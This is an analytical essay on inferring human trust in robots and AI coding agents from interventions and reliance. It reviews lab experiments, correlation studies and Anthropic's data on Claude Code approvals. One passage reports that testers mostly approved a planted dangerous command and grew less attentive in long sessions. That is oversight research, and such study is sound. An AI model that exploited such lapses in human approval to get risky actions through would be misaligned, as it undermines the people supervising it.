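where S is again the sigmoid function. Engagement runs from 0 to 10 and is roughly a tenth of the previous tracking score in percent, so a point of engagement counts for twice as much as a point of trust. A student with trust of 7 and engagement of 9 would interrupt 9% of hard attempts. If engagement fell to 7, the figure would be 18%. A fall in trust from 7 to 3 would have exactly the same effect, so an estimator without the tracking score couldn't distinguish a student who had lost confidence in the robot from one who had merely started watching it more closely. With only 11 students, both weights are rough.

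Students in this experiment interrupted at a rate of 0.095, compared with 0.173 in an earlier study from the same laboratory that had no second task. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different people.

Part of the reduction could come from the cost c. Students who interrupted the robot always missed the 75% tracking score that earned them up to half a point. Counting that loss lowers the break-even chance of success from 0.57 to 0.50 at the lowest. That shift is small, so if the second task did halve interruptions, it probably did so mainly by drawing attention away from the robot. A person looking at the ball may never consider whether the robot is about to fail, and the inequality describes only people who do. Being busy can also reduce reliance, as with Lee and See's pilot who has no time to engage a trusted autopilot.

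Mangalindan and Srivastava also suggest treating engagement in the second task as a measure of trust, since people who distrust a robot watch it more closely and do worse on other tasks. This may often be true, but it treats workload, a rival explanation for interruptions, as another sign of trust. Their experiment offers a way to separate the two because it set the ball's speed at random, and the faster speed lowered the average tracking score from 89% to 82%. Trust in the robot can't have caused that difference, so any change in interruptions between the two speeds would measure the effect of workload alone.

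### Effort, duty, curiosity and habit

A small change in effort can change what an operator does. If someone moves the joystick to the far side of the room and c rises from 1.2 to 1.5, the first operator in the example above leaves the robot alone even though her opinion of it hasn't changed, because intervening would gain her only 1.44 points.

Duty can make people intervene even when they trust the machine completely. A safety driver whose employer requires manual control near schools will take over there even if the car has never made a mistake. In the inequality, the rule makes c negative, because failing to intervene now carries a penalty. Curiosity can keep people from intervening even when they expect the machine to fail. An engineer might let a new robot try to pick up an object she expects it to drop because she wants to see how it fails.

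Operators can also act out of habit, without comparing prospects. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise AI coding agents, cites research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on the same subject, concludes that asking for permission does not ensure that the user has understood the request. An approval may therefore reflect only a habit of clicking the same button.

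### How users of coding agents approve and interrupt

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer, and they produce more records of supervision than any laboratory can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on the company's own agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it approve its own actions automatically, and they could interrupt it while it worked.

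Automatic approval and interruptions both became more common with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. An estimator based on automatic approval would therefore show trust growing with experience, while one based on interruptions would show it declining.

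Anthropic explains the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it runs, so they have little need to interrupt later. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, the rate of interruptions depends on when the user checks as well as on trust, and an interruption means something different if the user has already approved each action. An estimator would need to account for how the user supervises, but that choice may itself reflect trust.

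The comparison is between users at different stages, and people who reach 750 sessions probably found the agent useful from the start. They may also give it harder work, and users interrupt more often on complex tasks. The result also depends on how interventions are counted. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

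Users interrupt agents for more varied reasons than a model of trust would predict. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is reasonably consistent with expecting the agent to fail. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had already received enough help, in another 7% the user wanted to do the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. These last three groups make up nearly a fifth of the sample and need not involve any doubt about the agent's ability. Claude will have misclassified some interruptions, and it can only infer a user's reasons from the session.

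Interruptions also capture only a small part of users' disagreement. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they pushed back in words by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. An estimator that used only interruptions would miss about ten objections for every one it detected. These developers are early adopters and may be more exacting than most.

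The same logs show that acceptance can be ambiguous. Developers kept 65.0% of what the agent produced in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code that went into the project, against 55.9% in sessions where both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's output in the first group may have suited the task better, or that developers may have reviewed it less carefully.

Approvals seem to be even weaker evidence. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most requests concern routine commands, so a high approval rate is partly justified. To see whether people were reading the requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the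 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

That decline is a problem for the argument that changes in behaviour reveal changes in trust. Over a long session, an estimator would record fewer and fewer refusals and infer that trust was rising, but the testers may have stopped reading the requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most of the requests with an automatic check. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. The size of the effect may well differ in ordinary use.

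Default settings change what an operator's reliance implies about trust. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans began in a mode where a program reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, unless the user had chosen another setting. A user who has never opened the settings now gives the agent more freedom than a cautious user did in 2025, but the difference is not evidence of what either of them thinks of the agent.

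### Adding the other causes to the model

Designers of trust estimators can argue that these other causes do not rule out the method, because a model can include them as variables. Chen and colleagues' model already includes stakes, and Mangalindan and Srivastava's includes engagement in a second task. But each added variable requires data that a record of interventions does not contain.

| Cause | Where it enters | Extra data the estimator needs |
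|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | q | The operator's own rating, for each kind of task |
| Stakes | s − f | The value the operator places on each success and failure |
| Effort | c | The time a takeover requires and the work it interrupts |
| Second task | c, and whether the operator is watching | A running score on the other task, or a record of the operator's gaze |
| Duty | c, which can be negative | The rules the operator works under |
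| Habit | Outside the inequality | The number of similar requests the operator has already answered |

Self-confidence is the hardest of these to obtain without asking. The operator's record of manual work is a poor substitute. In Patton's second experiment, people's unaided accuracy had practically no correlation with their use of the aid (0.007), and in the third, unaided performance correlated only moderately with self-confidence (0.34). The estimator would therefore need ratings, but the main reason for inferring trust from behaviour was to avoid asking for ratings during work.

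Stakes are easy to include when an experimenter assigns the points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the values may be difficult to specify in practice, and suggest that a robot could learn them from human demonstrations. If those demonstrations include the operator's decisions to intervene, the robot will infer both the operator's values and the operator's trust from the same acts. A supervisor who often steps in when the robot handles wine glasses may distrust the robot or may place a high value on the glasses.

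Laboratory studies can measure attention by scoring a second task, such as one with a moving ball, but few jobs come with a score for the operator's other work. Gaze is another possible measure. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people work repeatedly with a coding agent while wearing smart glasses that record where they look, to study how closely they supervise it and whether a visible failure makes them more attentive. Such glasses would let an estimator distinguish an operator who watched the machine and chose not to act from one who was looking elsewhere. However, the method would lose its main convenience, which is that it relies on interventions the machine already logs.

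Habit is easy to track, since the machine can count its own requests. But trust may also grow with the number of successful requests, so the count alone isn't enough to determine whether habit or trust made the operator stop objecting.

Each added variable also has to be estimated from the same small number of interruptions. In the moving-ball experiment, 11 students interrupted the robot between 50 and 65 times in all, and Mangalindan and Srivastava used these interruptions to estimate separate weights for trust and engagement at easy and at hard objects. Self-confidence, effort and habit would each add at least one more weight. Interruptions also become rarer as a robot improves, so the estimator has the least evidence about operators who supervise the most reliable robots.

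## Do self-reported trust and reliance agree?

Estimators that infer trust from behaviour assume that people who trust a machine more also rely on it more. Researchers can test this by asking people how much they trust a machine and comparing their answers with how much they rely on it. The agreement is weak, though part of the weakness comes from how researchers measured trust and reliance.

Researchers usually express the agreement between self-reported trust and reliance as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, a person's trust rating predicts their reliance perfectly. At 0, it doesn't help predict reliance, and below 0, people who report more trust tend to rely on the machine less.

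### The average across people

Patton's dissertation begins with a review of correlations between self-reported trust and reliance. A year later, Patton and Wickens (2024) covered the same question in a journal article, *The relationship of trust and dependence*. They describe the average correlation across people as "quite low", which fits the dissertation's figures.

For the dissertation, Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of its parent society for papers on trust together with dependence, compliance or reliance. Papers qualified if they measured trust with any questionnaire at any point in the study and measured dependence by what people did. Patton excluded papers that reported only the accuracy of people's decisions, because a correct decision doesn't show whether the person followed the machine.

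Ten papers supplied 25 correlations between self-reported trust and reliance, which range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average 0.15. At the average, trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If both measures followed bell curves, a participant in the more trusting half would have about a 55% chance of also being in the more reliant half.

Patton calls 0.15 a weighted average, though the dissertation's discussion gives 0.13. Weighting the 25 correlations by number of participants gives 0.165, and a plain average gives 0.145. These differences are too small to matter, but both methods wrongly treat the correlations as independent. Five come from one paper by Chien and colleagues, two of them for 360 people and three for groups of 120. The three groups total 360, so the same people are probably counted more than once, and this paper carries half the weight in the weighted average.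 Six more come from two groups of people in a paper by Huegli and colleagues. Averaging within each paper first, so that each paper counts once, raises the result to 0.23.

The top of the range is also unreliable. The 0.71 comes from a six-person experiment by Muir and Moray, whose other six-person experiment gave −0.16. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. Without these two experiments, the highest correlation is 0.47.

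Selective reporting may have pushed the average up. Four papers contributed only one correlation each, all statistically significant and between 0.31 and 0.47. The other 21 correlations average 0.09. Patton notes that one of the four papers, by Wiczorek and Meyer, reported its significant correlation with reliance but gave no figure for a non-significant one with compliance. If the other three also left out non-significant correlations, even 0.15 is too high.

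The correlation with trust also depends on the kind of reliance. For reliance in the narrow sense, where people accept the machine's report that all is well, all nine correlations are positive and average 0.21. The ten for compliance with an alarm average 0.13, and the six for simply using the automation average 0.07. In all three papers that measured both reliance and compliance, trust was more closely related to reliance. Chancey and Handley's *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* discusses the possibility that people trust a machine's signals and its silence separately, in which case a single trust rating mixes two attitudes. A supervisor who leaves a robot alone is closer to accepting an all-clear than to obeying an alarm, so these results slightly favour estimators that infer trust from interventions. But a correlation of 0.21 leaves over 95% of the variation unexplained.

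Patton also averaged the correlations between trust and monitoring, meaning how much people look at the machine or check its data. Four correlations from three papers average −0.14, so people who trusted the machine more tended to check it less. The only positive one, 0.35, comes from an experiment in which people clicked to reveal more information before accepting or rejecting a suggestion. Because clicking takes more effort than glancing, Patton repeated the calculation without that correlation and got −0.31. Patton therefore suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

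Little evidence supports that suggestion. Two of the remaining three correlations come from the same 35 people, in a study of automated driving by Hergeth and colleagues, and the third comes from six people. Even a correlation of −0.31 would mean that trust accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in looking.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

All these correlations compare different people, but an online estimator has to follow one person over time. Trust and reliance can move together perfectly within each person and still show no relationship across people. Suppose one operator usually rates her trust at 8 out of 10 and stops the robot in 10% of its attempts. After a week of dropped objects, she rates it at 5 and stops 30%. A second operator usually rates his trust at 5 and stops 10%, and after the same bad week he rates it at 2 and stops 30%. Each operator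 relies on the robot less as trust falls, but both before and after the bad week, the two have the same stopping rate despite ratings three points apart.

A low correlation between people therefore doesn't rule out a useful estimator if it learns each operator's usual level, as OPTIMo does by fitting its model to each operator. A high correlation doesn't guarantee one either. People with a trusting temperament might rely on machines more in general, while their day-to-day changes in reliance depend on how busy they are. Changes in workload would then change the trust estimate even when trust stayed the same.

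Experiments that change the machine are more useful for estimating trust from reliance. Patton found six papers that varied the automation's reliability, and in them trust and dependence consistently rose and fell with it. This was true even in a study by Bowden and colleagues that changed only what people believed about the machine's reliability. Patton and Wickens add that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. If that holds for individuals, an estimator that assumed the two change at the same rate would underestimate each change in trust by half.

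These experiments are the easiest case, because a more reliable machine gives people a reason both to trust it and to use it. Their results are also group averages, which can rise together while many individuals change only one of the two. When researchers change the operator's workload instead, trust and reliance no longer consistently rise together. Patton describes three such studies. In one, higher workload came with more trust and more compliance, but reliance in the narrow sense was highest when workload was low. In another, neither trust nor reliance changed, though people looked at the automated task less. In the third, people looked at it less and trusted it less.

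The third result is a problem for the proposal to measure trust by how much people monitor a machine. A gaze-based estimator would count looking away from the machine as trust, so it would have recorded rising trust in an experiment where trust fell.

An overall correlation between trust and reliance can mislead. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which reports a fact-checking experiment, found an overall correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. But the correlation was negative within each group: −0.35 for people who saw no explanation, −0.17 for those who saw an explanation of the verdict, and −0.35 for those who saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty.

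Both results can be true if some kinds of explanation raised a group's average trust and average agreement together. But if these three groups made up the whole sample, differences between them would have to account for more than half of the variation in both measures. That would be a large effect for a change of explanation, so it is also possible that one of the measures was scored incorrectly. An estimator trained on the pooled data would learn to treat agreement as a sign of higher trust, although within each group it was associated with lower trust.

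### What moves one measure and not the other

If two measures track the same thing, whatever changes one should also change the other. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested this in *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026) with 298 people recruited online. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted from 15 students' grades, family background and finances whether each would graduate or drop out. An AI system offered a prediction for each student, 4 of them wrong. Participants did not learn whether their decisions were right until the end. After the last case, they filled in a trust questionnaire.

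Half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. The others had to make their own choice first and could change it after seeing the prediction. Within each half, some participants also saw an explanation that listed the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction.

Making people choose first raised their odds of accepting wrong advice by about 60% but had no overall effect on reported trust. People who said they knew more about university studies reported more trust in the AI but did not follow it more. Knowledge was not manipulated, so the more knowledgeable participants may also have differed in other ways.

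Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between reported trust and how often people agreed with the AI. Reported trust also correlated at 0.25 with the switch rate, which is how often people who first disagreed with the AI changed their answer to match it. The agreement and switch rates correlated with each other at 0.70, partly because every switch also counts as an agreement.

Agreement is also an imperfect sign of trust because people who had already reached the same answer as the AI agree with it without relying on it. Similarly, an operator who lets a robot reach for a can from the left, as she would have done, may be approving of the movement rather than trusting the robot.

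Sometimes reliance is high because nothing better is available. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) uses interviews and think-aloud sessions to study when students turn to AI and when they turn to human experts. They trusted the experts more but relied on AI more, because it was available at any hour and they could make mistakes in private. One student called AI "terrible at math" but used it late at night because it was the only option. The paper describes what students said and does not count how often they used each source, so the size of the gap between trust and reliance is unknown. But an estimator that counted requests to the AI would misjudge how much such students trust it.

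Reliance can also change without a change in reported trust when a robot adapts to its operator. In the trial of Chen and colleagues' trust-aware robot, people intervened less than with a robot that ignored trust, but their trust ratings did not differ.

The size of the correlation also depends on which questionnaire researchers use. In a study released in December 2025, 385 people read about a set of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and looking after themselves. They then read AI-generated advice and chose again. The researchers considered only people whose first choice differed from the advice, and counted them as relying on the AI if they switched to it. Wizwand's *Criterion Validity Analysis on Reliance on AI advice*, an online listing of published results, gives the correlations between reliance and three questionnaires:

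| Questionnaire | What people rated | Correlation with reliance |
|---|---|---|
| New scale for AI health advice, trust items | Trust in the advice they had just read | 0.37 |
| Trust in Automated Systems Survey | Trust in the system | 0.26 |
| Propensity to Trust Scale | Their tendency to trust technology in general | 0.09 |

The more specific the questions, the better the answers predicted what people did. Someone who validated an estimator against a questionnaire on technology in general could therefore conclude that the estimator does not measure trust, when the mismatch came from the choice of questionnaire. The new scale also has separate items on distrust, which predicted reliance less well than the trust items, with a correlation of −0.19.

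### Is the behaviour or the questionnaire at fault?

The weak correlations have two readings. Either reliance is a poor measure of trust, or questionnaires are. Measurement error affects both sides, and its effect on the correlation follows a simple rule:

measured correlation = underlying correlation × √(real share of ratings × real share of reliance)

Each "real share" is the fraction of the variation between people that comes from lasting differences rather than chance. If half of the variation in each measure were chance, an underlying correlation of 0.8 would be measured as 0.4.

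Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are distinct, partly because two measures usually need to correlate above 0.5 or 0.7 to count as measuring the same thing. But 15 decisions give a very noisy measure of reliance. Participants agreed with the AI 73% of the time on average. If all participants had had the same tendency to agree, chance alone would have given their agreement rates a standard deviation of √(0.73 × 0.27 / 15), or about 0.11. The actual standard deviation was 0.125.

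Chance could therefore account for about five-sixths of the variation in agreement rates, or less if some of the 15 cases were much easier than others. Suppose real differences between people account for one third of that variation and for 0.9 of the variation in questionnaire scores, a typical value for a good questionnaire. The underlying correlation would then be 0.25 / √(0.9 × 0.33), or about 0.46. If real differences account for only one sixth of the variation in agreement rates, it would be about 0.65. The attitude and the tendency could be much more closely related than a correlation of 0.25 would indicate, though they are probably still not the same thing.

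This correction supports the theory that trust guides reliance, but an estimator still has to work with the noisy behaviour. In the grocery-shelf experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, each operator saw 30 hard objects, and the robot asked for help with about a third of them. That left about 20 attempts that the operator could interrupt, and operators interrupted about four on average. Observing more behaviour would reduce the noise, but trust might change in the meantime.

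Low stakes may also have weakened the relationship between trust and reliance in experiments. Chancey and Handley propose that trust affects dependence only when the operator has an obvious choice and depending on the machine carries some risk. The participants in the student support office had a choice, but their mistakes harmed no real students and didn't affect their payment. Supervisors who would have to clean up the broken glass may act more in line with their trust, but a designer would need to check this for each job.

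Questionnaires have problems too. Spillner and colleagues collected one set of ratings for 15 decisions, so the ratings summarize a general impression. Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, a broad impression of the system, from reliance, which consists of separate judgments about each piece of advice. A person can trust an AI system highly overall and still reject its advice in three cases where it looks wrong. The correlation between trust ratings and reliance would therefore be low even if people answered honestly.

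Asking for trust ratings more often would match them to decisions better, but the questions may themselves change behaviour (the question-behaviour effect). For example, someone who has just reported doubts about a robot might watch it more closely. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, designed a study to test whether filling in a trust questionnaire affects how much people then depend on an AI system.

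When operators rate their trust afterwards, their behaviour can instead influence the rating. Patton cites an early suggestion by Sheridan that depending on a machine raises trust in it, because people want to trust what they depend on. If so, some of the positive correlation between trust and reliance comes from reliance causing trust. An estimator could still use the correlation to infer trust, but raising trust would increase reliance less than a designer might expect from it.

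Reliance seems to be a weaker measure of trust than self-report. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and a question about that attitude measures it more directly than reliance, which also depends on effort, workload and the alternatives. Trust should respond to the machine's reliability, and ratings do so more strongly than dependence does. Different questionnaires also agree much better with each other than with behaviour. In the health advice study, the trust items on the new scale correlated at 0.67 with the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. People tend to answer similar questions in similar ways, which inflates that figure, so it doesn't prove that either questionnaire is accurate.

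Designers who only want to forecast interventions could avoid the dispute by calling their variable a tendency to intervene. The new name would not change the estimator's accuracy, but they could no longer draw on research about how trust develops, or claim that the robot can detect when its operator trusts it.

### Can the claim that trust reduces intervention fail?

If a designer has no trust ratings and defines trust as whatever makes operators intervene less, the claim that trust reduces intervention is true by definition. Any change in interventions after a software update would count as an opposite change in trust. No experiment could contradict the claim, so we learn nothing from it about operators beyond how often they intervene.

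The same claim can look like a discovery when it comes from a fitted model. Mangalindan and colleagues report that operators are more likely to intervene when trust is low. But their fitting algorithm doesn't label its two hidden states, and it is natural to call the one in which operators intervene less "high trust". Once the modellers name the states this way, high trust means fewer interventions by definition.

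Other parts of the model could have turned out differently, so they offer some evidence about what the hidden state represents. After the robot dropped an easy object, operators in the high state often moved to the low one. After it succeeded with a hard object, operators in the low state moved to the high one with an estimated probability of 0.64 (±0.27). Trust should change in this way. A fixed trait would not change after one success, so the result counts against one rival interpretation, that the two states are two kinds of people, those who like to interfere and those who don't. The evidence is modest because the estimate is so uncertain.

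The effect of failures is less convincing, because the model also codes an interruption as a faulty experience. If an operator gets bored with watching and steers the arm for several objects in a row, the first interruption is coded as a faulty experience, and more interruptions follow it. Fitting the model to this sequence will indicate that faulty experiences lower trust, although the robot has done nothing wrong. Any other cause of interruptions in a row would produce the same result.

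The choice of data also favoured the trust label. Mangalindan and colleagues recruited 39 people and excluded six, some of them for not paying attention or for repeatedly checking their phones. Excluding them is reasonable in a laboratory, but an estimator in a warehouse would have to deal with people who look at their phones and never interrupt, who are the clearest case of reliance without trust.

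### The check against survey answers

Mangalindan and colleagues kept their operators' shelf-by-shelf trust ratings out of the fitting, so these can serve as an independent check. For each rating they calculated the model's belief that trust was high at that moment. They then took the median belief for each value on the 11-point scale and fitted a curve to the medians:

belief = 0.885 / (1 + e^(−1.184 × (rating − 2.932)))

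The belief rises with the rating, and this is real support for the label, since nothing in the fitting forced it to. But the curve also shows where the support is weak:

| Trust rating | Belief on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.88 |

The curve is almost flat between 6 and 10, so the model cannot distinguish an operator who trusts the robot moderately from one who trusts it completely. The belief changes mainly between 3 and 5. The robot's threshold for deciding whether to act or ask for help is 0.73, which corresponds to a rating of about 4.2, just above the lowest ratings anyone gave. According to Mangalindan and colleagues, the belief also varied more among operators who gave middling ratings than among those who gave high ones. No one gave a rating below 3, so the lower half of the S-shaped curve is a guess.

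The medians hide this variation. Two operators who both answer 4 might have beliefs of 0.3 and 0.9, and the robot would treat them in opposite ways even though the median looked reasonable. Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that the hidden state is "isomorphic" to the ratings, which normally means a one-to-one correspondence. A three-parameter curve fitted to at most eight medians supports only the weaker claim that the belief tends to be higher when ratings are higher. The medians also pool all 33 operators, so they don't show whether the belief follows changes in one operator's ratings.

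The running belief may match people's ratings partly for reasons unrelated to the operators' behaviour. The belief rises and falls with the robot's successes, failures and requests for help, and with interruptions, and people's ratings should also follow the robot's record. A running count of the robot's successes might therefore match the ratings equally well, without a hidden state or any information about what the operator did. Showing what the model adds would require comparing it with such a count.

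A second question in the survey raises a different difficulty. Mangalindan and colleagues also asked operators how much they had relied on the robot, on the same 11-point scale. The median answer rose steadily with the trust rating:

reliance rating = 0.63 × trust rating + 3.27

Someone who rated trust at 3 would rate reliance at about 5.2, and someone who rated trust at 10 would rate reliance at about 9.6. Because the two ratings rise together, a hidden state that follows one will probably follow the other. The survey check therefore can't show whether the hidden state represents trust or a general disposition to rely on the robot, which could also come from self-doubt, habit or dislike of the joystick. The two questions also had nearly the same wording and format, so some operators may have given similar answers to be consistent.

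### Testing trust against other labels

Separating trust from its rivals would require changes that affect one and not the other. An experimenter would fit the model first and fix its parameters, then recruit new operators, change one condition at a time, and ask about trust throughout. If the hidden state is trust, it should move when the ratings move and stay still when they do. Each rival predicts a different failure:

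| What the hidden state might be | Change to the experiment | Result that would count against the trust label |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the robot | Speed up a second task | The state moves towards high trust, but the ratings don't |
| Dislike of the joystick | Make the arm slower to steer | The state moves towards high trust, but the ratings don't |
| Self-confidence | Give some operators extra practice at steering | The state moves towards low trust, but the ratings don't |
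| Disposition to rely | Have the same people supervise a much worse robot | The ratings fall, but the state hardly moves |

Experimenters would have to collect separate ratings of trust and the rival, using questions specific to the robot and the task. Some operators should answer no questions until the end, so that experimenters can check whether asking changes behaviour. They would also need enough interruptions from each operator to tell a change from chance. If they pooled everyone's data instead, a match between the state and the ratings could come entirely from differences between people.

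Such a test also needs operators who distrust the robot, and the shelf robot gave its operators little reason to. At hard shelves, the model's figures are uncertain by ±0.15 to ±0.30 for operators with low trust and by at most ±0.07 for those with high trust. A robot that failed half the time would probably get more low trust ratings and more interruptions. A wrong trust estimate would matter most in those cases, because the robot asks for help when it estimates that trust is low.

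## What happens when the estimate sets the autonomy?

In the shelf experiments by Mangalindan and colleagues, the robot learns most about its operator when it tries a hard object, because trusting and distrustful operators respond differently to those attempts. When its estimated probability that trust is high falls below about 0.73, it stops trying hard objects and asks for help. A low estimate therefore stops the robot from gathering the evidence that could correct it.

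The fitted probabilities show how much evidence each situation provides:

| Situation | Operator's act | Probability if trust is high | Probability if trust is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tries a hard object | Interrupts | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Robot tries a hard object | Leaves it alone | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Robot tries an easy object | Leaves it alone | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Robot asks for help | Takes the joystick | 1.00 | 1.00 |

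An operator's act is stronger evidence about trust when its probabilities under high and low trust are further apart. An interruption at a hard object is 9.5 times as likely under low trust as under high trust, and an undisturbed attempt there is 2.2 times as likely under high trust as under low trust. At an easy object, an undisturbed attempt is only 1.03 times as likely under high trust, so it would take about 26 of them to provide as much evidence as one undisturbed attempt at a hard object. A request for help provides no evidence, because every operator responds by taking the joystick.

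### After one interruption

The published parameters are enough to calculate what the robot does after an interruption. The figures below come from that calculation, and Mangalindan and colleagues do not report them as results.

One interruption at a hard object takes the belief from 0.82 to 0.57 and starts a run of requests for help. Each request changes the belief by this rule:

new belief = old belief + 0.13 × (1 − old belief)

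| Requests since the interruption | Belief that trust is high |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.75 |

The model's belief that trust is high passes the threshold after the fourth request, although the operator did the same thing all four times. The log would be the same whether the operator had decided never to trust the robot again or had pressed the wrong button. The belief recovers only because the model assigns a probability of 0.13 to a request turning low trust into high.

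If 0.13 is correct, the recovery is justified, because about three in four operators with this history do have high trust by then. But the forecast uses no new observations, so it can't distinguish these operators from those whose trust hasn't recovered, and the robot resumes with both.

The forecast also depends on a poorly known number. Given the reported uncertainty of 0.17, values from zero to 0.30 are all plausible. The number of requests that follow one interruption varies a great deal over that range:

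| Value in the model | Requests before the robot tries a hard object again |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.13 | 4 |
| 0.06 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 23 |
| 0 | It never does |

In the second experiment, each participant encountered 20 hard objects while working with the trust-aware robot. With a value of 0.02, an early interruption would have kept the robot asking for help until the end.

The robot uses the value its designers put into the model, whether or not it is correct. If requests never restored anyone's trust but the model still contained 0.13, the robot would resume after four requests even though the operator's trust had not changed. If the fitted value had been zero and the threshold had stayed the same, the robot would never try a hard object again, because neither requests nor successes with easy objects would raise its estimate of the operator's trust. A planner that recomputed the threshold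 might avoid this by accepting more risk, since a hard attempt would then be the only way to restore trust.

The pause would be longer if the estimator also treated the interruption as evidence of low trust. The belief would then fall to about 0.30, and the robot would need seven requests to recover.

### How much the belief depends on the operator

One fault always makes the robot withdraw. Even if the robot were certain that trust was high, a dropped hard object or an interruption would lower its belief to 0.67. The robot then asks for help with the next two to five hard objects, depending on how high its belief was before the fault.

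If the robot knew operators' trust exactly, it would never ask an operator whose trust is always high for help with a hard object, and it would always ask one whose trust is always low. Under the published rule, it asks the first for help with about 46% of hard objects and the second with about 72%, even if it never drops an easy object.

Most of the requests to the trusting operator follow the robot's own errors. About four in five of the faults in that case are dropped objects, which happen whatever the operator thinks. Real operators would lose some trust after a drop, so the robot's caution would often be justified. But the rule comes close to simply asking for help a few times after any fault and then trying again, which needs no estimate of trust.

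Withdrawing also affects trust. If the robot tried the hard object instead of asking for help, the chance of turning low trust into high would be about 29% instead of 13%, after allowing for interruptions and drops, because a visible success restores trust 64% of the time. The two components of the 29% are uncertain by 0.27 and 0.30. If they are roughly right, a robot that asks for help denies distrustful operators the experience most likely to restore their trust.

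With a distrustful operator, trying the object earns 0.54 points on average and asking for help earns 1, so trying loses points in the short run. The opposite mistake, asking a trusting operator for help, loses only about 0.18 points per object, or 0.7 points over four requests. An estimate of trust that is too low therefore does little harm in the shelf task, but it would do more in a task where the operator's time was more valuable.

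### When the operator has little chance to step in

An estimate that is too high can also sustain itself. Suppose a robot works faster when it estimates that its operator's trust is high, so the operator has time to step in on only one attempt in ten. Distrustful operators, who would interrupt 57% of hard attempts if they had time, now interrupt 5.7%, and trusting operators interrupt 0.6%. An uninterrupted attempt is then only 1.05 times as likely under high trust as under low trust.

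An estimator that ignored the change of speed would still count each undisturbed attempt as 2.2 times likelier under high trust. If it started with a 0.30 belief that trust was high, five undisturbed attempts in a row would raise that belief to 0.96, when the correct figure would be 0.36. Even operators who distrusted the robot would leave all five attempts undisturbed 75% of the time, compared with about 1.5% if they had time to react. These figures reflect only the evidence from the operator's behaviour and leave out any changes in trust during the attempts.

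The fast robot can still learn that it is wrong, because an interruption remains 9.5 times as likely under low trust as under high trust. A single interruption would lower its belief that trust is high from 0.96 to 0.69. The robot that only asks for help, by contrast, learns nothing at hard objects. However, the fast robot's correction might come late, after it has dropped objects that the operator expected it to drop but had no time to save.

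Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 101 papers on trust in automation and identified conditions that change how closely reliance follows trust. One is decisional freedom, the operator's freedom to choose whether to use the machine. The less of it operators have, the less their reliance reflects their trust. A request for help removes this freedom because someone has to steer the arm, and a fast robot nearly removes it because the operator has no time to object. So when a system sets autonomy from estimated trust, it also changes how well the operator's behaviour measures trust.

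*How Can I Trust You?*, a study of risk and failures in automated driving, makes the related point that the form reliance can take depends on the situation of use. In a car that steers, controls its speed and watches the road, a driver can show trust by leaving the system on and watching the road less. Keeping hands on the wheel is weaker evidence of distrust in a car that requires it.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists behaviours that earlier work recommended as indicators of trust in medical research on aviation. One of them is reliance, defined as not trying to override the automation, even when it makes mistakes. Under that definition, a pilot who had no time to override would get the same score as one who saw no need to.

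In their own simulator study, Ranes and colleagues measured reliance as the time 17 military aviators left automation running. The aviators could turn it on themselves or accept a prompt from the system. Higher workload made them more likely to accept a prompt, but neither trust questionnaire predicted their use of the automation. A machine that prompted more often whenever it estimated high trust could therefore increase reliance through timing alone, especially with busy pilots.

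Trust measures can also depend on who starts the automation. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 Army aviators do four cockpit-like tasks at once while a program predicted their workload and automated some of the tasks. In some sessions the program took over by itself, and in others it suggested a takeover and waited for the aviator to accept. The trust measures, which combined a questionnaire with reliance and gaze, differed enough that a statistical classifier could use them to identify the kind of session about 74% of the time.

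An estimator that used such measures would partly detect how the machine had taken control. The aviators may also have actually trusted the system more when it waited for their consent, as Vogl and colleagues conclude. Their summary results cannot separate these two possibilities, and both would change the estimate in a working system.

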